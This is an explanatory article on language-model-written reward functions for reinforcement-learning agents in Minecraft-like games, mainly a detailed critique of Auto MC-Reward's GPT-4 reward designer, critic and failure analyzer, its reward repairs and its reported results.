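# Rewards and exploration goals written by language models in open-world games such as Minecraft

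## Why do open-world games need extra rewards, and what can a language model supply?

Open-world games are video games that place players in a large, often randomly generated world and let them choose most of what they do there. In Minecraft, the best-known example, people gather materials, make tools, build houses and fight monsters in a landscape of blocks. AI researchers use such games to study reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by trial and error. The program learns from rewards, numbers that measure how well it is doing, but open-world games provide very few of them. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to make up for this with language models, programs like GPT-4 that learn from large amounts of text. They have the language model write reward functions, suggest goals, compare events or pick the next task, and then use its output to train a separate game-playing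 agent.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in steps. At each step the game is in some state (where everything is, what the player carries) and the agent observes part of it. The agent picks an action, the game moves to a new state, and a reward comes back, which may be zero. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the sum

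r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward of 1 that lies 1,000 steps ahead adds only about 0.00004 to the sum.

The agent starts out acting roughly at random, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The agent therefore can't learn until it receives some reward by chance. This happens often with a dense reward, which arrives at many or all steps and signals progress. A sparse reward arrives only at rare events such as success or death.

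A small Minecraft task shows how much this matters. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, built a research version of Minecraft with thousands of ready-made tasks, one of which is to milk a cow with an empty bucket. The sparse reward for this task pays only when the milk is in the bucket. The dense one, which the researchers wrote by hand, is

rₜ = 10 · max(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ, 0) + 200 · [milk collected]

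where dₜ is the shortest distance to the cow that the agent has reached so far in the episode, and the bracket is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Every new closest approach earns a little, and stepping back and forth earns nothing extra. Agents with the dense reward milked the cow in 62.8% of test episodes, though results varied widely across the three training runs (± 40.1 points). Agents with the sparse reward never managed it. The gap was smaller where success lay close at hand: for killing a spider, with a diamond sword and full armour from the start, the figures were 87.5% and 47.8%.

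Adding intermediate rewards like these to speed up the learning of a given task is called reward shaping, and it takes skilled labour. The cow formula uses exact distances that the agent does not observe, and someone had to think of rewarding the agent only when the distance reaches a new minimum. Fan and colleagues supplied dense rewards for only a small subset of their tasks because of the labour involved.

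### From wood to diamond

Some Minecraft tasks are short, such as milking a nearby cow. The standard long task is to obtain a diamond, starting with bare hands. The player hits a tree to get logs, turns the logs into planks, and uses the planks to make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. With the wooden pickaxe, the player mines stone to make a furnace and a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The furnace smelts the ore into iron for an iron pickaxe, the first tool in this chain that can mine diamond. The player must then find a diamond, deep underground and often near lava. An agent rewarded only for the diamond earns nothing for the earlier steps.

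Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, measured how many actions proficient human players need to craft items in Minecraft, using mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second. The median player needed about 970 actions to make a crafting table, 2,790 for stone tools and 24,000 for diamond tools. Random play does not reach the crafting table. A single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so if a random policy attacks half the time, its chance on any one try is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. An agent following this policy in front of a tree would take about 3.7 billion years, on average, to get its first log.

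Baker and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of 2022 could not solve such tasks from scratch. They instead trained a network to imitate the play in about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft video, then used it as the starting policy for reinforcement learning. On its own, this network made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the human players the team had hired. After reinforcement learning, it eventually made diamond tools. Imitation shortens the search a great deal, but the agent still has to explore.

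### Three test worlds

Most work on rewards from language models uses one of three games, which differ in what the agent observes and what earns reward.

Minecraft defines no reward, so researchers have to supply their own. In MineDojo, the agent receives the screen image, its own inventory, position and health, and the blocks immediately around it. At each step it chooses a movement and can also take one other action, such as attacking, placing a block or crafting. Crafting is a single action, which makes the game much easier to explore than if the agent had to craft with a mouse. For 1,581 of the tasks, people have written a test that decides whether an episode succeeded. Another 1,560 tasks, such as building a haunted house, have no such test because nobody knows how to write one.

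*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a small two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft and designed for fast experiments. The agent receives a 64 × 64 pixel image showing its close surroundings and, underneath, its inventory. It has 17 actions and can unlock 22 achievements, from collecting a sapling to collecting a diamond. It earns +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, loses 0.1 for each health point lost, and gains 0.1 for each one regained. These rewards are more frequent than a reward for the diamond alone, but still sparse.

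Hafner also measured random play in Crafter, which gives a more optimistic estimate than the one for Minecraft's native controls. Random actions collect wood in 24.4% of episodes, place a table in 4.4%, make a wooden pickaxe in 0.3% and collect stone in 0.0%. Seven milestones remain after the wooden pickaxe: stone, a stone pickaxe, coal, iron, a furnace, an iron pickaxe and the diamond. If each cut the odds by a further factor of ten, roughly in line with the earlier steps, random play would collect a diamond in about one in three billion episodes. Hafner allows agents a million training steps in total, far too few to expect a diamond at that rate.

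NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is the hardest of the three. The player must descend through more than 50 randomly generated levels to fetch an amulet and then escape with it. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a research environment with 93 actions. The agent observes a grid of symbols, its character's statistics, its inventory, and short text messages about events in the game. The reward depends on the task. One task rewards increases in the game's score, another gives 100 for reaching the staircase to the next level, and a third gives 1,000 for finding the Oracle, a character found somewhere between levels five and nine. Winning can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and *BALROG* (2024), a collection of game tests, lists sparse reward among the reasons why agents trained from scratch do badly at NetHack. Even the denser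 score reward is an imperfect guide, because expert players can win while deliberately keeping their score low.

### Rewarding novelty

Before language models, researchers usually dealt with sparse rewards by giving the agent a bonus for seeing something new. This bonus is called an intrinsic reward because the training system generates it itself, and the agent learns from the sum of the bonus and the game's reward. In a small world, the system can count visits to each state and shrink the bonus as the count grows. Counting doesn't help in a large world, where almost every visit is to a new state, so the system has to measure how familiar a state looks.

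Random network distillation, from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, is the standard example. It uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, so it turns each observation x into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's experience to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the predictor's error,

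i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

which is small for observations like those the predictor has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. Earlier methods had the network predict what would happen next in the game, and this had a well-known flaw: a television showing static is unpredictable forever, so an agent that earns reward for prediction errors will stay and watch it. A fixed target avoids this particular trap, because the right answer for a given observation never changes.

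The method did very well on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Agents with no reward except the bonus consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. New rooms in that game lie behind locked doors, so seeking novelty largely coincides with making progress. In bigger worlds, agents can find novelty without making much progress. Hafner's Crafter agents with only the novelty bonus collected wood in 49.6% of episodes, twice as often as random play, and made a wooden pickaxe in 2.5%, but never collected iron. Their overall score, an average over the achievements that gives extra weight to rare ones, was 2.0%, compared with 1.6% for random play and 50.5% for human experts.

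In NetHack, Küttler and colleagues found that the bonus alone produced no significant progress through the dungeon, even when the dungeon was the same every time. Adding it to the task reward raised one character's success at finding the first staircase from 77% to 91% but lowered another's from 80% to 67%. They suspect that novelty is too easy to find, since nearly everything an agent meets in NetHack is new. The bonus can also fade too soon. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes how the predictor eventually generalises so well that its error disappears, and Küttler and colleagues had to slow the predictor's training for this reason. In either case, the bonus doesn't distinguish a staircase from a patch of floor.

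Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) argue in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that most of the novelty in a large world is irrelevant to any task a person would care about. For example, the leaves of a tree move in endlessly new ways, and a household robot could keep trying new arrangements of the furniture indefinitely.

### What a language model can add

People explore differently because they use what they already know. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to open a locked door. When the agent first finds a key, nothing in its experience connects keys with doors, but a human player would pick the key up at once. Internet text contains many such connections, and a language model trained on it can supply them when prompted. In the systems discussed here, the agent still learns to move and fight through reinforcement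 learning, so the language model can help without playing the game. It influences what earns reward or what the agent practises, in four main ways.

One thing a language model can supply is reward code, a program that computes the reward and that people can read and edit. In *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes such programs for Minecraft tasks and revises them after failed attempts. The code runs at every step without calling the language model again, but it can only use the quantities that the researchers pass to it, such as the agent's health and its distance to the nearest block of each type.

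ELLM, a system by Du and colleagues, generates goals that suit the agent's current situation. A program called a captioner turns the game state into a sentence, and a language model then suggests things to try, such as chopping a tree when one is in view. The agent earns a reward when a caption of what it has just done is close enough in meaning to a suggestion. It is rewarded for trying these exploration goals because they may prove useful later, whatever the final task is.

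Motif needs only a language model's preferences between events. The model reads two NetHack messages at a time and picks the better one, or neither, and a small network turns these choices into a numerical reward. Klissarov and colleagues chose this design because judging is often easier than generating. With this reward, agents reached the third and fourth dungeon levels, on tasks where agents using random network distillation never succeeded.

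Finally, a language model can choose which task the agent should learn next. Older methods choose by numerical criteria such as learning progress, which favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. A system called OMNI adds a language model's judgement of which tasks are interesting enough to spend time on.

The four can also be combined. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes code that generates goals, partly because asking it for new goals throughout training is slow and expensive.

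People still decide what counts as success. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the agent starts underground with an iron pickaxe and succeeds when diamond ore is in view and less than 2 distance units away. If a reward written by a language model raises the success rate, it may do so by leading the agent to useful states sooner, while people still define the goal (exploration shaping). Or the reward may rank behaviours as the designer would, including in cases the designer did not spell out (intent capture).

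Two agents might both reach diamond ore and pass the test, even though one has worn out its only pickaxe on the way. A player who wanted the diamond would much prefer the run with the working pickaxe, because only that agent can mine the ore. A reward that captured the player's intent would favour that run too, while one that brings agents to the ore more often but values both runs equally only helps with exploration. The success rate would be the same with either reward, so a higher rate doesn't show whether a language model's rewards captured what people wanted or mainly helped the agents explore.

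## How does Auto MC-Reward write and revise a reward function?

Auto MC-Reward uses GPT-4 to write a reward function and revise it based on how the agent failed. Li and colleagues released the system in December 2023 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2024. GPT-4 has three roles, each with its own prompts. The Reward Designer writes the code, the Reward Critic reviews it, and the Trajectory Analyzer looks for the causes of failed episodes.

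One round of the loop runs as follows:

1. The Designer receives a description of the task and writes a reward function in Python. From the second round on, it also receives the previous function and the Analyzer's advice.
2. The Critic either accepts the function or returns a critique, which the Designer uses to revise it. The Critic reviews the code up to three times.
3. An agent trains with the function. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to the Designer.
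4. The trained agent plays test episodes. The Analyzer reads the last 32 steps of 10 failed ones, suggests why they failed and advises the Designer on what to change.

In the published pseudocode, if the Critic rejects the code three times, the Designer revises it once more, and that version goes into training without another review. Every round of training starts from the same policy, so the agent doesn't carry over behavior learned under an earlier reward. The loop returns the reward function and agent from the last round, even if an earlier round did better. Because GPT-4 runs only between training runs, Li and colleagues call the computation it requires negligible.

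The reward function only has to adjust the behaviour of an agent that can already mine. The agent first learns by imitating about 153 hours of play by Ghost in the Minecraft, an earlier system in which a language model makes plans and hand-written scripts carry them out. It then trains with reinforcement learning for 256,000 frames, or about three and a half hours of play at 20 frames per second. During this training, an extra penalty keeps the agent's policy close to the one it learned by imitation, so that it doesn't forget skills such as digging tunnels.

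### What people supply

The main prompts for all three roles first describe GPT-4 as a proficient Minecraft player and then describe the task. For the diamond task, the objective is to find and approach a diamond with a higher success rate and to avoid death. The prompt then states the starting conditions, the 2-metre success test, and that the agent's starting height, 11, is the most common level for diamonds. It also gives a procedure, which is to explore horizontally, face the diamond and approach it.

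A list of game facts follows. A block is 1 metre long, and the agent moves 0.2 metres per step and turns 15 degrees at a time. It can see blocks up to 64 metres away, within 35 degrees to either side and 30 degrees up or down.

The people who set up the task also decide what the reward code can use. Its inputs are:

- the distance and direction of the nearest block of each type in view, at the current step and the previous one;
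- changes in the inventory since the previous step;
- the agent's health, from 0 to 10;
- the agent's position and viewing angles at every step so far;
- an empty dictionary in which the code can store values from one step to the next.

The game environment computes exact distances for the reward code, but the trained agent receives only the screen image and its own coordinates.

For the cow-killing task, Li and colleagues had to add two more inputs, the damage the agent has dealt and the number of creatures of each kind it has killed. They also tried the system on MiniGrid, a much simpler game in which the agent must cross a room without touching rivers of lava. For this game, they rewrote the task description, the game facts and the inputs, and kept the rest of the prompts unchanged.

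According to the paper, the prompts deliberately leave out strategy, such as the difficulties of the task, good search patterns, and the advice to avoid lava. But it is hard to say what counts as strategy. The Designer's diamond prompt has the instruction to "explore horizontally" at the best level for diamonds, which is advice an experienced player would give a beginner. It also has an instruction to avoid death and includes lava in a list of common blocks. The prompt for finding a tree on the plains warns that the agent may have to walk a long way.

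The diamond prompt never connects lava with death. GPT-4 could have made the connection from its general knowledge of Minecraft, since lava is one of the best-known dangers of mining. But its first draft of the diamond reward didn't mention lava, and GPT-4 added it only after an agent had died.

### Signs instead of sizes

The Designer has to write two functions. One, called sparse, covers reaching the goal and heavy penalties such as death. The other, called dense, covers signs of progress along the way. The system keeps only the sign of each result and combines them:

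R = sgn(sparse) · 1 + sgn(dense) · 0.1

Here sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, so the reward at any step is 0, ±0.1, ±0.9, ±1 or ±1.1. Li and colleagues fixed these sizes to keep the reward within a reasonable range and to let GPT-4 concentrate on which situations to reward or punish rather than on fine-tuning numbers.

The numbers inside each function still matter a little, because the code adds them up before the formula takes the sign. In one published version of the diamond reward, the dense function gives +1 for getting closer to a visible diamond and −1 for getting further away. It subtracts 1 if lava is in view, 1 if health has dropped and 2 if the agent looks too far up or down. A step towards a diamond with lava in view therefore adds up to zero and gets no reward. An agent that sees lava, loses health and looks too far up at once gets −4, which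 the formula turns into −0.1, the same as for seeing lava alone.

So the Designer can make one consideration outweigh another, but it can't penalize a bad step more than a slightly bad one unless it moves the penalty into the sparse function. The revision prompt still includes an instruction to consider rebalancing the reward and penalty values.

### Three repairs to the diamond reward

The paper illustrates the loop with a reward function for the diamond task that was revised three times. The first version included a reward for moving, presumably to make the agent explore. The trained agent went back and forth between two neighbouring positions and collected the reward each time, which is an example of reward hacking. With the team's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.1 at every step forever adds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, ten times the reward for a single success. The Analyzer found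 the repeated positions in the failed episodes, and the Designer changed the code to reward only positions that the agent hadn't visited before.

The agent also kept dying in lava. The reward already penalised lost health, but this hadn't taught the agent to avoid lava, probably because health starts to fall only once the agent is burning. On the Analyzer's advice, the Designer added a penalty for having lava in view.

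This led to a new hack, in which the agent learned to tilt its head up or down until the lava was out of sight. The reward code receives only the blocks in view, and the view covers 30 degrees above and below the line of sight, so a tilt of 45 degrees removes anything at eye level. The agent avoided the penalty while staying just as close to the lava, and it could no longer explore properly. The Designer then added a penalty for looking too far up or down. To get lava out of view without a penalty, the agent now had to turn left or right, and digging on in the new direction took it away from the lava. Li and colleagues describe this as the desired strategy, and a video on their project page shows the agent steering clear of lava twice on its way to a diamond.

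In each case the reward matched what the team wanted in ordinary situations but not in a situation that the agent found during training. The final reward still penalises the sight of lava, although nobody wanted an agent that avoids seeing it, and a second rule blocks the easiest way to exploit that penalty. The repairs work because the agent's remaining options happen to be good ones, so the successful behaviour is weak evidence that the code expresses the goal of staying safe.

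The published programs also don't quite match this history. The paper's supplement prints four versions of the diamond reward in full, and none contains the reward for new positions. No published program includes all three repairs.

### A transcript with errors that the Critic passed

Three of those four versions appear in a transcript of the whole exchange with GPT-4 over one revision. The transcript begins with a short first draft that rewards the agent for approaching a visible diamond and penalizes it for moving away or losing health. The draft also gives a large bonus for reaching the diamond and a large penalty for dying.

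The Critic rejected this draft because the code compared the agent's health with a value that hadn't been stored yet. The Designer fixed that, the Critic approved the fix, and an agent trained with the new code. After the Analyzer read the failed episodes, the Designer added the penalty for lava in view, and the Critic approved the revised code.

All three versions in the transcript contain two further errors. Their last line computes

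R = sgn(dense) · 1 + sgn(sparse) · 0.1

with the two weights the wrong way round. The code also pays the bonus for reaching the diamond only at less than 1 metre, while the success test in the same prompt says 2. The Critic had three chances to notice either error and mentioned neither.

The table compares the rewards the last version in the transcript gives with the rewards it would give if it had the required weights and the 2-metre test.

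| Event | As the prompt requires | As the transcript's code computes it |
|---|---|---|
| A step towards a diamond 10 metres away | 0.1 | 1 |
| Lava in view, no diamond in view | −0.1 | −1 |
| A step that brings the agent within 1.5 metres of a diamond | 1.1 | 1 |
| A step that brings the agent within 0.9 metres of a diamond | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Death in lava, if health reads 0 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

With the swapped weights, any step towards the diamond earns almost as much reward as the step that reaches it, and glimpsing lava is penalised almost as heavily as dying in it. The team rescales all rewards during training, but this doesn't change their proportions. The wrong distance also means that the code will rarely give its success bonus if the episode ends on success, because an agent that moves 0.2 metres per step will usually pass the 2-metre mark well before the 1-metre mark.

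The Critic missed the distance because its instructions, in bold type, exempt it from checking the reward function against the task description. The prompt does include that description, with the 2-metre test. The Critic's job is to check the required format, the facts of the game, and whether the code does what its comments describe. That job included catching the swapped weights, because the prompt gives the correct formula twice, but GPT-4 overlooked them.

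The Critic also approved code that didn't match its comment. The comment above the new lava rule reads "If the agent is close to lava", but the code tests whether lava is in view, and that lava could be 60 metres away. Agents learned to exploit this rule by looking elsewhere. The prompt may have contributed to the oversight, because it includes the instruction "do only rely on the comments", apparently with a "not" missing.

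The error the Critic caught was the least dangerous, because Python would have stopped at the first step with an error message, which the system would have sent to the Designer anyway. The swapped weights and the wrong distance produce no error message, so the agent trains with them in place and the numbers look plausible.

The Critic can also help catch another kind of silent error. Li and colleagues give the example of a rule that checks for "magma" when the game's name for the block is "lava". Such a rule never applies and doesn't cause a crash, but a reviewer with the list of block names can spot the mistake. Li and colleagues found that agents did somewhat better at the diamond task with the Critic than without it.

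The transcript shows that the Critic's approval is poor evidence that a reward function follows its written specification, let alone what the designer intended. It doesn't establish that the reported agents trained with a faulty reward, since the other printed version of the diamond program has the correct weights, the 2-metre test and the rule against looking up. The main text also gives the success distance as 1 metre in one place and 2 in another, so the team may have changed it at some point.

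### What the Analyzer can see

The Analyzer works from records of play and is not given the reward code. Li and colleagues separated its job from the Designer's so that the Analyzer doesn't have to process the details of the code and the Designer doesn't have to process long lists of positions. For each failed episode, the Analyzer receives the last 32 actions with the agent's positions and nearby blocks, as well as the agent's final health and inventory. It also receives the overall success rate.

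The transcript contains two failed episodes, and in one of them the agent dies in lava. The 32 recorded steps of that episode cover 1.6 seconds, at 20 steps per second, and the agent is never more than 0.41 metres from the lava. The record shows clearly that lava killed the agent, but not how the agent got there. It may have dug into the lava from the side, fallen in, or walked past it several times before. The Analyzer reported that the agent had died in lava without trying to get away, and recommended training it to avoid dangerous blocks.

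In the other episode, the agent is alive and in full health at the end. In its last 32 steps, it hits stone, walks a short distance and hits stone again. This is reasonable behaviour for a miner, so whatever went wrong must have happened earlier. An episode can last 60,000 steps, or 50 minutes of play, and 32 steps are about 0.05% of that. The Analyzer's report doesn't mention this episode.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and attribute it to the limited length of text that the language model could process. They say the Analyzer would miss failures such as never exploring new areas or circling around lava. The three failures that the loop repaired, which were shuttling between two positions, burning, and staring at the ceiling, all show up within a second or two of play. An agent that searched the same large cave for half an hour would look fine in any short extract. Language models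 can now read far longer records, so a new version of the system could relax this limit.

The Analyzer receives only failed episodes, so a longer record wouldn't help with successful ones. If an agent reaches the diamond ore with a worn-out pickaxe, for example, the episode counts as a success and the Analyzer never receives it. The Analyzer also can't check whether a suspected cause of failure was just as common in successful episodes.

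*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a related problem in training language models with automatic checkers. When a checker accepts wrong answers, the paper shows, even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting them. The Analyzer's records of positions and blocks contain more information than a checker's verdicts, but the success test determines which episodes the Analyzer reads.

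Li and colleagues also tried a version of the Analyzer that relies less on Minecraft-specific data. They used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to describe the last few frames of a failed episode in words. In the published example, GPT-4V described a player breaking through a stone wall, meeting flowing lava and stepping back. The researchers then prompted the Analyzer to assume that the player had died and to give the most likely reason and the most feasible remedy.

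The Analyzer correctly identified lava, but much of its advice was meant for a human player, such as carrying buckets of water and listening for bubbling. None of the agent's 14 actions pours water, and the reward code has no access to sound. The caption also describes the player as cautious and probably looking for a safe way around the lava, but these intentions are guesses from a few images. Even if captions worked well, they would replace only the Analyzer's data, and the reward code would still need exact distances from the game.

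### Other language models on the lava case

Li and colleagues used the lava episode to compare eleven language models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and several sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral. A model passed as Analyzer if it identified lava as the reason for the failure, and as Designer if it added a lava penalty to the reward function. Mistral Medium did better than GPT-4, which surprised the team because they regarded it as a small model. They recommend a broader comparison before anyone chooses a model based on these results.

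The test also covers only one failure, which has an obvious cause. A model passes in the Designer role by adding the sort of penalty that made agents look away from the lava, so a model that wrote this flawed rule would score as well as one that wrote a better rule, such as one based on how close the lava is. Telling the two rules apart would require training an agent with each or working through cases by hand.

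All eleven models are long out of date. A current model would probably notice the swapped weights, since this only requires comparing two lines carefully. Other errors would be impossible for any reviewer to detect from the same prompt.

### Checking the code against the game

One such error may be in the death penalty. The code applies the penalty only when health is exactly 0, and the prompt describes health as a whole number. But in the record of the lava episode, the agent is dead with a final health of 0.5. If the reward code received that value, it didn't apply the penalty. None of the three components had both the code and the record. The Critic and the Designer had the code, and the Analyzer had the record. The Designer also had a short written summary, but it didn't mention the final health. The version of the program with the correct weights has the same rule.

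The rule against looking up raises a similar doubt. It treats the last number in each position record as the up-and-down angle, as the Designer's prompt specifies. But the Analyzer's records list the two viewing angles in the opposite order. If the reward code had also received them in that order, the rule would have restricted the agent's compass direction instead of its up-and-down angle. The trained agent did learn to turn left and right, which suggests that the code received the angles as described. Either way, the Critic would have approved the rule, because it can compare the code only with a description of the inputs.

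Running the code on a few invented situations would settle such questions with little effort. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends something similar for the programs that check answers when language models are trained. It advises fuzzing them before training, which means feeding them many varied inputs and looking for wrong answers that they accept. For the diamond reward, two cases would have exposed both errors in the transcript. A step towards a distant diamond should return 0.1, but the code returns 1. Standing still 1.5 metres from a diamond, with no lava in view, should return 1, but the code returns 0. A recorded death from the real game would also have tested the health rule.

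Some later systems add more checks. In CARD (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a component called the Coder writes and verifies the reward code. A second component, the Evaluator, gives feedback on training and on recorded episodes, and evaluates the reward using preferences between episodes. Comparing episodes could reveal that a reward function gives a higher reward for staring at the ceiling than for walking around the lava, if the comparison includes both kinds of episode.

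Checks of this kind depend on someone knowing the right answer for each case. The prompt gives the right answer for the distance to the diamond but not for the worn-out pickaxe, because the objective mentions only diamonds and death, and the inputs don't include the condition of the tools.

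## How much did Auto MC-Reward gain, and compared with what?

Auto MC-Reward did better than every other reward that Li and colleagues tried on each of their three main tasks, leading the next-best reward by between 5 and 11 percentage points. Its lead over the agents' starting policy ranged from 6 points for finding diamonds to 71 for finding trees.

### The starting policy and PPO

The agents could already do a lot before GPT-4 wrote any reward. Li and colleagues further trained Baker and colleagues' network (VPT) on 153 hours of play by another agent, Ghost in the Minecraft (GITM). GITM reads the positions of surrounding blocks directly from the game, which the network imitating it can't do.

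From there, the agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, and a second network predicts how much reward should follow from each state. An action that leads to more reward than predicted becomes more likely, and one that leads to less becomes less likely. PPO also limits the size of each update. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A is the amount by which the reward exceeded the prediction, PPO maximises the average of

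min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.9, 1.1) · A)

where clip keeps ρ between 0.9 and 1.1. Once a good action has become 10% more likely, raising its probability further brings no benefit until the agent has played again with the new policy.

Many small updates can still add up to a large change, which is why the training also needs the penalty for drifting from the imitation policy:

0.125 · Σ π₀(a) ln(π₀(a) / π(a))

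Here π₀(a) is the probability of action a under the imitation policy, π(a) is its probability under the policy in training, and the sum runs over all 14 actions. The penalty is zero when the two policies match and grows as the policy in training gives less probability to actions that were likely under the imitation policy. Another term, with a weight of 0.1, rewards randomness in the policy, which keeps the agent trying different actions. Each training run lasts 256,000 frames, whichever reward is used.

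### Diamonds, trees and cows

Besides the diamond search, there were two tasks in which the agent starts on a grassy plain and has 2,000 steps to get near a tree or a cow. Li and colleagues compared Auto MC-Reward with four other rewards:

- the sparse reward;
- curiosity, a bonus for novelty;
- self-imitation, which encourages the agent to repeat past actions that led to high reward;
- MineCLIP, a network from the MineDojo project of Fan and colleagues, which measures how well the screen image matches a written description of the task. The better the match, the higher the reward.

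They also tested the imitation policy without further training, and a simple script that keeps walking or digging in one direction and occasionally turns.

| Method | Diamond found | Died looking for diamond | Escaped lava | Tree reached | Cow reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple script | 18.6% | 74.3% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 10.8% |
| Imitation only | 38.9% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Sparse reward | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 4.3% | 12.6% |
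| Curiosity | 39.3% | 55.1% | 46.0% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| Self-imitation | 39.7% | 54.8% | 47.2% | 42.5% | 23.5% |
| MineCLIP | 40.5% | 54.0% | 47.8% | 65.6% | 44.9% |
| Auto MC-Reward | 45.2% | 45.2% | 70.0% | 73.4% | 56.3% |

For trees, most of the gain came from having any dense reward. A curiosity reward, which contains no information about trees, raised the success rate from 2.5% to 45.8%. Trees are rare on the plains, and a bonus for visiting new places presumably encourages the agent to walk far enough to find one. MineCLIP added another 20 points because its reward goes up when a tree comes into view. Auto MC-Reward's code also rewards each step towards a visible tree, which added a further 8 points.

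MineCLIP's reward hardly varied underground, where one stretch of rock looks much like another, so agents trained with it did little better than the imitation policy. Agents trained with curiosity or self-imitation also did little better than that policy.

The cow task was new to the agents, because GITM's recorded play contains no cow hunts. Li and colleagues watched the imitation policy's successes and thought most looked like luck. Auto MC-Reward more than doubled the success rate, but their published example of a cow reward has a serious flaw. It gives 0.1 for every step on which a healthy agent moves, unless the agent is moving away from a visible cow, and at most 1.1 for reaching the cow. Walking around for most of an episode adds up to about 10, as moving back and forth did under the first diamond reward. If reaching the cow ends the episode, an agent that maximised this reward would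 avoid reaching it.

Li and colleagues don't specify whether the agents in the table trained with exactly this version. If they did, the 56.3% is a clear case of exploration shaping. The reward would have raised the success rate by keeping the agents moving and drawing them towards any cow in view, while training was too short for them to discover that endless wandering earns more reward than success.

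### Surviving longer in the diamond search

The average distance that agents covered helps to explain the gain in the diamond results. The imitation policy covered 102.2 metres per episode and Auto MC-Reward's agents covered 142.8, or 40% more, but their success rate rose by only 16% in relative terms. Dividing distance by successes and by deaths gives one diamond per 263 metres and one death per 184 metres for the imitation policy, and one of each per 316 metres for Auto MC-Reward.

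So the written reward made agents less likely to die, which gave them more time to come across a diamond. It didn't make them better at finding diamonds along the way. The rise in lava escapes from 46.8% to 70.0% supports this. Some of the extra time yielded no diamond, since timeouts rose from 5.5% to 9.6% of episodes, assuming every episode ends in success, death or a timeout.

The prompt's objective includes avoiding death, so the lava result fits both intent capture and exploration shaping. The reward may reflect the designers' wish for a safe agent, or it may only keep the agent alive long enough to reach the ore. A task in which safety made success less likely could separate these explanations, but in this one safety helps the agent succeed. The result is also modest as a measure of safety, since the agents still died in 45.2% of episodes.

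### What each component added

Li and colleagues repeated the diamond experiment without the Critic, without the Analyzer, and without either.

| Components | Diamond found | Escaped lava | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 38.9% | 46.8% | 102.2 m |
| Designer | 35.1% | 30.4% | 75.8 m |
| Designer and Critic | 40.5% | 40.7% | 95.2 m |
| Designer and Analyzer | 43.1% | 64.8% | 130.6 m |
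| All three | 45.2% | 70.0% | 142.8 m |

With the Designer alone, which trains on GPT-4's unrevised reward, the agents ended up worse on all three measures than the imitation policy they started from. Li and colleagues present this result as a success because they compare it with the sparse reward's 0.5% rather than with the imitation policy.

The Analyzer made the largest difference, adding 8.0 points without the Critic and 4.7 with it. Most of the improvement in lava escapes appears only in the rows that include the Analyzer. As with the lava penalty, the most important knowledge came from failed episodes. The Critic added 5.4 points on its own but only 2.1 with the Analyzer, perhaps because some faulty code shows up in the agent's behaviour and is then fixed following the Analyzer's advice.

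The rows also differ in how much trial and error they involved. The three repairs to the diamond reward imply four training runs, or about a million frames, while each competing reward had one run of 256,000 frames. A fairer test would give the other methods the same total number of frames, for example by letting a person adjust the curiosity bonus three times.

### The whole route to a diamond

Li and colleagues also tested agents on obtaining a diamond from scratch. They used written rewards to improve four stages: collecting logs, stone, iron ore and diamonds. None of the agent's 14 actions crafts anything, so a separate mechanism presumably handles the crafting.

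In forests, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 36.5%. The agent had already reached about four-fifths of the final rate before a language model wrote any rewards. The improvement probably came from more than one stage. If the last stage was as hard as the separate diamond search, better searching accounts for a relative increase of about 16%, and the earlier stages account for another 9%.

On the plains, the rate rose from 0% to 28.1%, the largest gain on the full task. The imitation policy couldn't collect logs there, so it never got past the first step. The gain came mainly from solving this early exploration problem. Once the written reward had taught the agent to find trees, it could do much of the rest of the task with skills it had learned by imitation.

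Smaller tests gave similar results. In 2,000 steps, agents with written rewards reached a pig in 67.3% of episodes (25.0% for the imitation policy), a sheep in 60.6% (23.5%) and a chicken in 54.5% (36.4%). Given 4,000 steps, they killed a cow and collected its meat or leather in 40.8% of episodes, compared with 13.3%. In MiniGrid, Auto MC-Reward beat the sparse reward in 9 × 9 rooms with either one or three rivers of lava. Each test had only one comparison, so none shows whether another dense reward would have done as well.

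### The sparse-reward baseline

The largest gains in the paper come from comparisons with the sparse reward. In the cow task, Li and colleagues emphasise that Auto MC-Reward scored 43.7 points higher. But the sparse-reward agents had fallen from 22.4% to 12.6% during training, so the gain over the starting policy was 33.9 points. In the diamond task, the sparse-reward agents fell from 38.9% to 0.5%, so an agent never trained with any reward would have been a much stronger baseline.

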